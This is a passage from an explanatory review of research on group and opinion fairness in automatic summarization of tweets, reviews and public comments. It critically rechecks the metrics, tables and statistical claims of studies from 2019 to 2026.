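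De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, explain that once some values are negative, the coefficient no longer measures concentration, even if it stays below 1. Their formula also requires a positive average. Shandilya and colleagues describe no adjustment for negative scores. Adding 1 to every score would make them all non-negative, and the three summaries above would get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, in the right order. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.94 are hard to interpret until someone recomputes the scores this way.

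The automatic version of the measure avoids negative numbers. A program extracts keywords from the tweets, links those that occur in the same sentence, splits the resulting network into clusters, and treats each cluster as an opinion. It then assigns each sentence to the most similar cluster. An opinion's exposure is the fraction of its sentences that appear in the summary, and the bias score is the Gini coefficient of the exposures.

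This score correlated with Perceived Opinion Bias at 0.93 to 0.96, although the two are based on different ideas of fairness. Under the human score, a fair summary represents every opinion equally, while under the automatic one it gives more space to opinions that more sentences express. The scores may agree here because the authors had removed near-duplicate tweets, leaving few tweets per opinion. Keyword clusters are also closer to topics than to opinions. Among the election opinions, readers listed both that Clinton had a solid plan to defeat ISIS and that she had fought ISIS for years without success. A program that groups by keywords could easily count these as one opinion.

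### What the writers thought

In *Fairness for both Readers and Authors*, Chhikara, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) surveyed people about algorithmic summaries of their writing. The three surveys covered Brexit in the UK, mandatory COVID-19 vaccination in the US, and whether Indian IT companies prefer to hire women in campus recruitment. In each survey, 30 authors wrote six to eight sentences, and six other people made reference summaries by choosing the 10 to 12 most relevant pieces of text. Participants were split equally between the two opposing camps, or between the two genders in the recruitment survey. Seven standard algorithms then summarized the authors' text, and the authors rated each summary from 1 to 10.

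The study gives these results for vaccines, with ranks in brackets:

| Summarizer | ROUGE | Authors' rating | CROSSEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClusterRank | 0.292 (7) | 6.188 (1) | 0.183 (2) |
| DSDR | 0.307 (6) | 6.186 (2) | 0.148 (6) |
| LUHN | 0.335 (4) | 5.688 (3) | 0.188 (1) |
| LexRank | 0.403 (2) | 5.686 (4) | 0.167 (3) |
| SummaRuNNer | 0.440 (1) | 5.438 (5) | 0.163 (4) |
| LSA | 0.345 (3) | 5.188 (6) | 0.132 (7) |
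| SumBasic | 0.334 (5) | 4.625 (7) | 0.150 (5) |

The two summaries the authors rated highest had the lowest ROUGE scores, and SummaRuNNer, which had the highest ROUGE score, ranked fifth in their ratings. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the authors' ratings was −0.54, but with only seven algorithms, it would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to make chance an unlikely explanation. The correlation was also negative in the other two surveys, but three negative results would happen by chance one time in eight.

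Thirty people rating the summaries in whole numbers could not produce an average of 4.625 or 6.188. The only number of raters up to 30 that could produce all of five of the seven averages is 16, so perhaps only about half the authors rated the summaries. The other two averages, 6.186 and 5.686, look like misprints of 6.188 and 5.688. If they are, DSDR tied with ClusterRank, and LexRank tied with LUHN.

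Since a platform can't survey its users about every summary, Chhikara and colleagues propose an automatic substitute called CROSSEM. Each author *i* has a set of approved posts, *V<sub>i</sub>*, that they would like to see in the summary *S*. Author *i*'s satisfaction is the similarity between *V<sub>i</sub>* and *S*, from 0 to 1, and CROSSEM is the average satisfaction of all *N* authors:

CROSSEM(*S*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of sim(*V<sub>i</sub>*, *S*) over all authors *i*.

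CROSSEM correlated positively with the authors' ratings in all three surveys. The paper's introduction describes the correlation as high, but the rank correlation on vaccines is 0.50, which is again too low to rule out chance with seven algorithms. CROSSEM ranked DSDR, one of the authors' favorites, sixth.

Authors rarely supply a list of approved posts, so Chhikara and colleagues suggest assuming that each approves only their own text. CROSSEM then closely resembles FairSumm's coverage score, because both are higher when a summary resembles the input as a whole. If most authors agree, repeating their view raises the average. An author could also count as satisfied by a post that contradicts them. With plain word counts, "vaccines should be mandatory" and "vaccines should not be mandatory" have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

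An author might also prefer a stranger's clearer version of the same argument to their own post, or dislike a summary that includes their post but mocks their side. Chhikara and colleagues could have used the surveys to test this by comparing each author's rating with whether the summary included their text, but they report only averages for each algorithm.

A single rating from 1 to 10 also mixes several judgments. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a language model's summary of other people's opinions. They gave separate scores for how well it reflected their own view, how informative and balanced it was, and whether policymakers should use it. This design allows for a person to be represented by someone else's words.

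The same study shows how hard it is to say who belongs to a minority. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on AI, the researchers asked another 1,000 people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. They also used a program to find unusual answers. Fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by either method were flagged by both. For example, one person who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't feel like a minority. An automatic judge trained on the human ratings generally scored the summaries as representing both kinds of minority less well than everyone else.

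To serve both readers and authors, Chhikara and colleagues add α times a normalized ROUGE score to (1 − α) times a normalized CROSSEM score, and a platform chooses α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, they report that LexRank produced the best vaccine summary. They don't say how they normalized the scores, and the result depends on the method. Dividing each score by the highest in its column would put SummaRuNNer first, with 0.93 to LexRank's 0.90.

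The formula also depends on ROUGE measuring reader satisfaction, which is doubtful. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested many summary metrics and found that no family of them agreed better than chance with the preferences of readers who had a specific question in mind.

The average can be high even when a few authors are very unhappy, so Chhikara and colleagues also compute the Gini coefficient of the authors' satisfaction scores. The scores are never negative, so the earlier problem doesn't arise. But the coefficient measures only equality, so a platform that used it alone could choose a summary that leaves every author equally dissatisfied. LSA had the lowest CROSSEM score of the seven, yet its satisfaction scores were the second most evenly spread, after LexRank's.

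### Counting stances instead of people

In *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023) addressed the readers' preference for balanced opinions. They used 178 clusters of about 20 tweets each on three COVID-19 topics: masks, stay-at-home orders and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A classifier labeled each tweet and each summary sentence as for, against or neutral. The researchers computed an F1 score by comparing the stances present in the summary with those present in the tweets. If the tweets contain all three stances and the summary only two, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

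Among the models of that time, BART, a summarizer from 2019, scored highest on masks (0.81) and the CDC (0.74), and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored highest on stay-at-home orders (0.80). These rankings are dated, but the results also show that a summary can closely resemble its input while leaving out a side. Hybrid TF-IDF, an older extractive method, produced the summaries most similar to the tweets overall on all three topics, yet scored only 0.37 for covering the stances on masks.

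This approach needs an accurate classifier but no information about the writers. Huang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82%, and for the CDC they had to use a classifier trained on tweets about Anthony Fauci.

Their score also gives full credit for a stance after a single sentence, whether one person held it or nineteen. They chose this deliberately to measure the variety of opinions rather than their quantity, but it is close to equal representation, applied to stances instead of groups. A summary meant to show how common each view is would need a proportional version of the score. And because there are only three categories, opposing masks because of asthma and opposing them as an attack on liberty count as the same opinion, so a summary can omit either argument without lowering its score.

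## How have other researchers tested and extended the work?

Distinguishing a summarizer's bias from chance requires many summaries from the same source. In *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, Keswani and Celis (2020) used tweets from 2013. Earlier researchers had estimated each writer's likely population group with a language model based on census data. Keswani and Celis kept about 102,000 tweets in African-American English and 1.06 million in white English. They drew samples of 5,000 tweets, varied the share of African-American English from 8.7% to 90%, and ran seven summarizers on 50 samples at each share.

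In short summaries, most of the summarizers selected too few tweets in African-American English on average, even when these made up more than half of the sample. The partial exception was Hybrid TF-IDF, a word-frequency method, which did better in longer summaries. When the sample was split evenly between the two dialects, less than 40% of the tweets Centroid-Word2Vec selected were in African-American English. Chance can't explain that shortfall, because the average of 50 random draws would typically miss the true share by only about one percentage point.

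This is much better evidence of bias than the 2019 counts, though it covers only the clearest examples of each dialect. Keswani and Celis kept a tweet only if the model assigned it to a dialect group with at least 99% confidence, which removed about 98% of the collection. They suggest the programs react to differences in form, since tweets in African-American English averaged 8 words and those in white English 11, but they did not test this explanation.

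They also ran the seven summarizers on the Claritin tweets from the 2019 study. In their version of the data, men wrote 38% of the tweets. In the 100-tweet summaries produced by Hybrid TF-IDF and by TextRank, 62% of the tweets were by men. That is five standard deviations above the share expected from random selection, so these two programs clearly favored men on this material. In the other five programs' summaries, men's share was between 30% and 41%, which could be due to chance.

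### Fairness without a label for every post

Keswani and Celis object that FairSumm needs a group label for every post. Such labels often don't exist, some people may not want to be labeled, and dialects change too quickly for a classifier to keep up. In the 2019 paper's own test, the quotas lost most of their effect once a fifth of the labels were wrong, which supports the objection.

Their alternative needs labels only for a small control set, which had 20 tweets for Claritin, half by each gender. An existing summarizer gives every post *x* an importance score *A*(*x*). The program then scores *x* against each control post *z*:

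*DS*(*x*, *z*) = (1 − α) × *A*(*x*) + α × sim(*z*, *x*), with α usually 0.5.

The method picks the best post for each control post in turn, and repeats the round until the summary is full. Suppose one post has an importance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.2 to a control post, while another has 0.5 and 0.8. If the two measures are weighted equally, the method picks the second post, which scores 0.65 to the first's 0.55. A control set with many kinds of writing therefore tends to produce a summary that includes many kinds of writing.

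The table compares this method with FairSumm on Claritin. "Balanced" marks the versions that use the control set.

| Summarizer | Tweets by men | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSumm | 50% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| LexRank | 41% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| LexRank, balanced | 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| SummaRuNNer | 35% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| SummaRuNNer, balanced | 43% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Centroid-Word2Vec | 41% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
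| Centroid-Word2Vec, balanced | 44% | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Keswani and Celis describe their summaries' ROUGE scores as close to FairSumm's. The recall scores are close, but FairSumm's F1 is 0.08 higher than that of the best balanced version. They measure gender balance as distance from 50%, which is equal representation. LexRank's original summary passes the 80% rule, but its balanced one fails it.

Using the control set does not guarantee more balanced summaries, either. On another set of tweets labeled by gender, it made the summaries two programs produced less balanced.

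### Three dialects and the order of the input

Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this kind of test, DivSumm, in *Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries*. For each of 25 topics, such as Netflix and the Grammys, it has 30 tweets in each of three dialects (African-American, Hispanic and white English). For every topic, two volunteers each picked five tweets and wrote a five-sentence summary, without knowing that the study was about dialect. The three 2019 datasets each covered one topic and had only extractive reference summaries.

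The Representation Gap is the largest group's share of the summary minus the smallest group's. The volunteers had a gap of 0.08, and three extractive programs had gaps of 0.04, 0.15 and 0.17. Five tweets can't be divided among three groups more evenly than 2/2/1, a gap of 0.2, so the published figures must come from averaging each dialect's share over all topics before taking the difference. They therefore reflect a consistent tilt across topics, not the balance of individual summaries. Choosing five tweets at random for each topic would give a gap of about 0.085 by the same method, so the volunteers show no sign of favoring a dialect, and there is only a hint of favoritism in the two programs with the largest gaps.

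Olabisi and colleagues also adapted ClasswiseSumm, the 2019 method that summarizes each group separately. They fed the group summaries back into the summarizer for a second round, which removed the quota. The average gap rose from 0.12 to 0.15, but because of this change, the result doesn't count against the original method.

In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) gave seven abstractive models the same tweets, either shuffled or sorted by dialect. They scored how similar in meaning each summary was to the tweets in each dialect, then took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The difference averaged 0.04 when the tweets were shuffled. When they were sorted, it was 0.14 with white English first, 0.11 with Hispanic English first and 0.09 with African-American English first. On average, the models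 favored whichever dialect came first. Quality scores hardly changed, so checking only those scores would not reveal the bias.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. BART's gap rose from 0.01 when the tweets were shuffled to 0.23 when those in white English came first. The gap for Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model tested, stayed at 0.05 or 0.06. Whatever the order, its summaries were closest in meaning to the tweets in white English and furthest from those in African-American English. Olabisi and Agrawal caution that similarity in meaning is only a proxy for fairness.

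### What to count when no posts remain

The 2019 test counts the posts selected for a summary, but an abstractive summary contains no selected posts. A sentence like "many users found the drug effective, though some had headaches" may draw on hundreds of tweets by both men and women, so there is no *n* to divide by *N*.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, compare shares of text instead. The source share *p<sub>x</sub>*(*v*) is the fraction of the source's words that group *v* wrote. The summary share *p<sub>y</sub>*(*v*) estimates how much of the summary reflects that group. In the simplest version, a program credits each word of the summary to every group that used it. Two other versions use language models to compare meanings.

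Their main metric, the Binary Unfair Rate, is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group has

*p<sub>y</sub>*(*v*) < 0.8 × *p<sub>x</sub>*(*v*).

The 0.8 threshold comes from the earlier work, but this test is more lenient. It compares a group's share of the summary with its share of the source, while the 80% rule compares the group's selection rate with that of the most favored group. In the 2019 test, men wrote 38% of the input tweets about Claritin and 32% of the tweets in LexRank's summary. Their share of the summary was 84% of their share of the input, which would pass this test, but the summary failed the 80% rule with a ratio of 0.77.

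Zhang and colleagues reused the Claritin and US-Election tweets and added four other datasets. They tested nine language models of 2022 and 2023, eight of them on everything:

| Dataset | Groups | Unfair summaries, range over eight models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 2 | 62–68% | 66% |
| US-Election tweets | 3 | 79–87% | 80% |
| Yelp reviews | 3 | 36–46% | 39% |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 74–84% | 75% |
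| Supreme Court arguments | 3–10 | 95–98% | 97% |
| Public debates | 2–10 | 84–91% | 88% |

The ninth model, Claude Instant, received only full-length transcripts and failed on 99% of the court arguments and all of the debates. Failure rates depended far more on the dataset than on the model, partly because a summary of ten speakers has more ways to fail than a summary of two groups.

Zhang and colleagues found that human summaries were unfair more often than GPT-3.5's on both datasets where they compared the two. By the word-matching version of the measure, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. Adding a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's instructions lowered its share of unfair summaries on the Claritin dataset from 51% to 47%.

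One weakness of the word-matching version is that it counts words used by both groups toward both, so a summary made only of shared words looks like an even split. If one group wrote 80% of the source, the metric would score that summary as unfair to the majority, even if the two groups had agreed on everything.

### Training a model to be fair

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained models to write fairer summaries, rather than giving them instructions, which leave the model itself unchanged. They describe their method, FairPO, in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*.

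They use two measures based on coverage. A separate language model estimates how strongly each sentence of the summary follows from a given post, and the post's coverage is the average of these estimates. Subtracting the average coverage of all the posts from one post's coverage shows whether the summary favors or neglects that post.

- **Equal Coverage** averages these differences within each group for one summary, ignores the signs of the group averages, and takes their mean.
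- **Coverage Parity** does the same after pooling the differences from a whole collection of summaries.

Lower values are fairer on both measures. Suppose one summary covers positive reviews 0.06 better than average and negative reviews 0.06 worse, and the next does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind, Equal Coverage is 0.06 and Coverage Parity is 0, because Coverage Parity detects only imbalances that consistently favor the same group, while Equal Coverage also includes those that cancel out across summaries. Despite its name, Equal Coverage corresponds to proportional representation, because it requires every post to have the same chance of being covered.

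FairPO builds its training examples as follows:

1. The model summarizes a set of posts, and the program finds the groups with the most and the least coverage.
2. The program removes a tenth of the posts, all from the best-covered group, and the model writes another summary. It then does the same for the worst-covered group.
3. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected example.
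4. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred summary. Examples that would correct the model's overall tilt get more weight.

Li and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on product reviews labeled by sentiment and on tweets labeled by ideology or stance. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Equal Coverage, before → after | Coverage Parity, before → after |
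|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

The training improved Coverage Parity by 62% to 73%, but Equal Coverage by only 12% to 21%. It removed most of the consistent bias across summaries and left individual summaries nearly as uneven as before. A platform that publishes thousands of summaries might accept that, though someone who reads only one would see little difference.

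Training left the quality of the summaries about the same, according to an automatic judge, but instructing the models to be fair sharply reduced the quality of Llama's and Gemma's summaries.

Human readers also compared 30 pairs of review summaries. In each pair, one summary came from FairPO and the other from a standard training method that used the same fairness score. The readers judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other summary fairer in 9. Li and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but a two-sided sign test on the 27 pairs where readers chose one gives a *p*-value of 0.12.

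Like the 2019 paper, FairPO addresses fairness between groups, but it lacks that paper's guarantee that every summary meets a quota. Its advantage is that it needs group labels only during training, so the trained model can summarize posts by people whose groups nobody has recorded.

### Language models that select posts

Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2025), in *Fair Summarization*, returned to extractive summaries with quotas. Each input had 60 tweets from DivSumm, split equally between two dialects, and each six-tweet summary had to include three from each dialect. Equal and proportional representation are therefore the same in this test.

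Their first method, FairExtract, pairs each tweet with a similar one in the other dialect. It sorts the pairs into three clusters and puts the most central pair of each cluster into the summary. The second, FairGPT, labels the tweets by dialect and asks GPT-3.5 to choose three from each. Because the model sometimes shortens or alters a tweet, a program matches each sentence in its output to the original tweet that shares the longest sequence with it. If the match is too weak or the split isn't 3/3, the process repeats. This took 1.6 repetitions on average and never more than ten.

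The fairness score *F* is 1 minus the Representation Gap, so a 3/3 split scores 1. SUPERT scores summary quality automatically, without a reference summary.

| Method | *F* | SUPERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.732 | 0.525 |
| Random tweets, three per dialect | 1.000 | 0.526 |
| FairExtract | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| GPT-3.5 without quotas | 0.698 | 0.668 |
| FairGPT | 1.000 | 0.644 |

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues conclude that methods without quotas could be fairer. In theory, an unbiased random draw has an average *F* of 0.70, and the seven summarizers they tested without quotas all scored between 0.68 and 0.73. By this measure, none was clearly less balanced than a random draw. A quota prevents a summary from being unbalanced by chance, which may still be worth doing when the summary has only six places.

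Making GPT-3.5's summaries fairer lowered their SUPERT score only slightly, from 0.668 to 0.644. FairExtract's result is weaker, because it scored barely higher than tweets chosen at random under the same quota. When Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues average quality and *F* into one score, even random tweets chosen under a quota beat all of the older summarizers without one, so the combined score mostly rewards meeting the quota.

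Kripabandhu Ghosh and Abhijnan Chakraborty, who coauthored the 2019 paper, have also used language models to select posts, without Saptarshi Ghosh. In *LaMSUM*, Chhikara, Sharma and colleagues (2024) summarized reports of sexual harassment from five Asian cities, with between 545 and 867 reports per city. LaMSUM splits the reports into batches of 100 and shuffles each batch three times to counter the effect of order. A language model picks 50 reports from each shuffled version, and a voting rule combines the picks. Proportional approval voting, which keeps one group of voters from deciding the whole selection, worked best. The votes come from the model's three runs, not from the people who wrote the reports.

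LaMSUM doesn't test fairness between groups. The reporting platform records age and gender, but Chhikara and colleagues used only the text and measured ROUGE and entropy, a measure of variety. They take LaMSUM's high entropy, between 7.8 and 8.6, as a sign that it covers more kinds of harassment. But with 14 categories of harassment, entropy can't exceed about 3.8 bits, so the figures probably measure the variety of words. LaMSUM also tends to choose longer reports, and their length alone would raise the entropy.

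### Smaller models and the tests of 2026

Organizations often make a language model cheaper to run by shrinking it, for example by pruning, which deletes the parameters that seem to matter least. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) asked whether pruning makes summaries less fair. They pruned three open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and had them summarize product reviews and the 2019 election tweets. Their four measures, which include the Binary Unfair Rate, all compare the summary with the mix of opinions in the source.

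Fairness generally fell as the researchers deleted more parameters, even where quality held up, and the choice of pruning method mattered more than the sample texts used to guide it. They also propose their own method, HGLA, which deletes parameters that respond weakly to the input but strongly affect the output. Its results were mixed. When right-leaning tweets guided the removal of 40% of Llama 3's parameters, the share of unfair summaries fell by 10 percentage points with HGLA but rose by 2 points with Wanda, an established method. But when left-leaning tweets guided the pruning, HGLA worsened the balance of opinions in Gemma's summaries on one measure at every level of pruning.

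Human judges also ranked HGLA first of five methods, using the opinion-listing procedure from the 2020 study of six readers. HGLA led the runner-up by 30 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. That lead corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. Huang, Fayek and Zhang had picked a setting that already looked favorable for fairness.

A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, summarize news events that left, center and right outlets had all covered. They scored the summaries on both equal and proportional representation, citing the 2019 paper for the latter. Mid-sized models did better overall than the largest, and the models gave too little space to the center and too much to the left and right. The study did not test any 2026 frontier models.

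The order of the articles had no significant effect, whereas sorting the tweets by dialect did. The proportional score is open to question because it treats a classifier's confidence as a share of the text. For example, a 60% probability that a summary leans left is counted as if 60% of its text leaned left.

*Whose Story Gets Told?*, also from April 2026, examined summaries of interviews in which people describe their own lives. Each summary covers one person, so people don't compete for space, and fairness means preserving each person's story equally well. The summaries shared about as much wording with the interviews for every group, but how closely they matched the interviews in meaning varied. One of the three models, Qwen-7B, preserved the meaning of Black men's interviews less well than everyone else's.

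The newest test uses public comments on proposed government rules rather than social media. US agencies must invite these comments, and some researchers have suggested using language models in the process. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark from November, compares comments written by models with those of the groups that responded. Sixty percent of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the human ones, and only 0.8% of the models' claims came from personal experience. The DOCKET researchers warn that a model summarizing 100,000 comments would also reduce them to "what the median lawyer would have said". This is a prediction, because the models in the benchmark wrote their own comments without other people's to work from, and a summarizer would have all 100,000.
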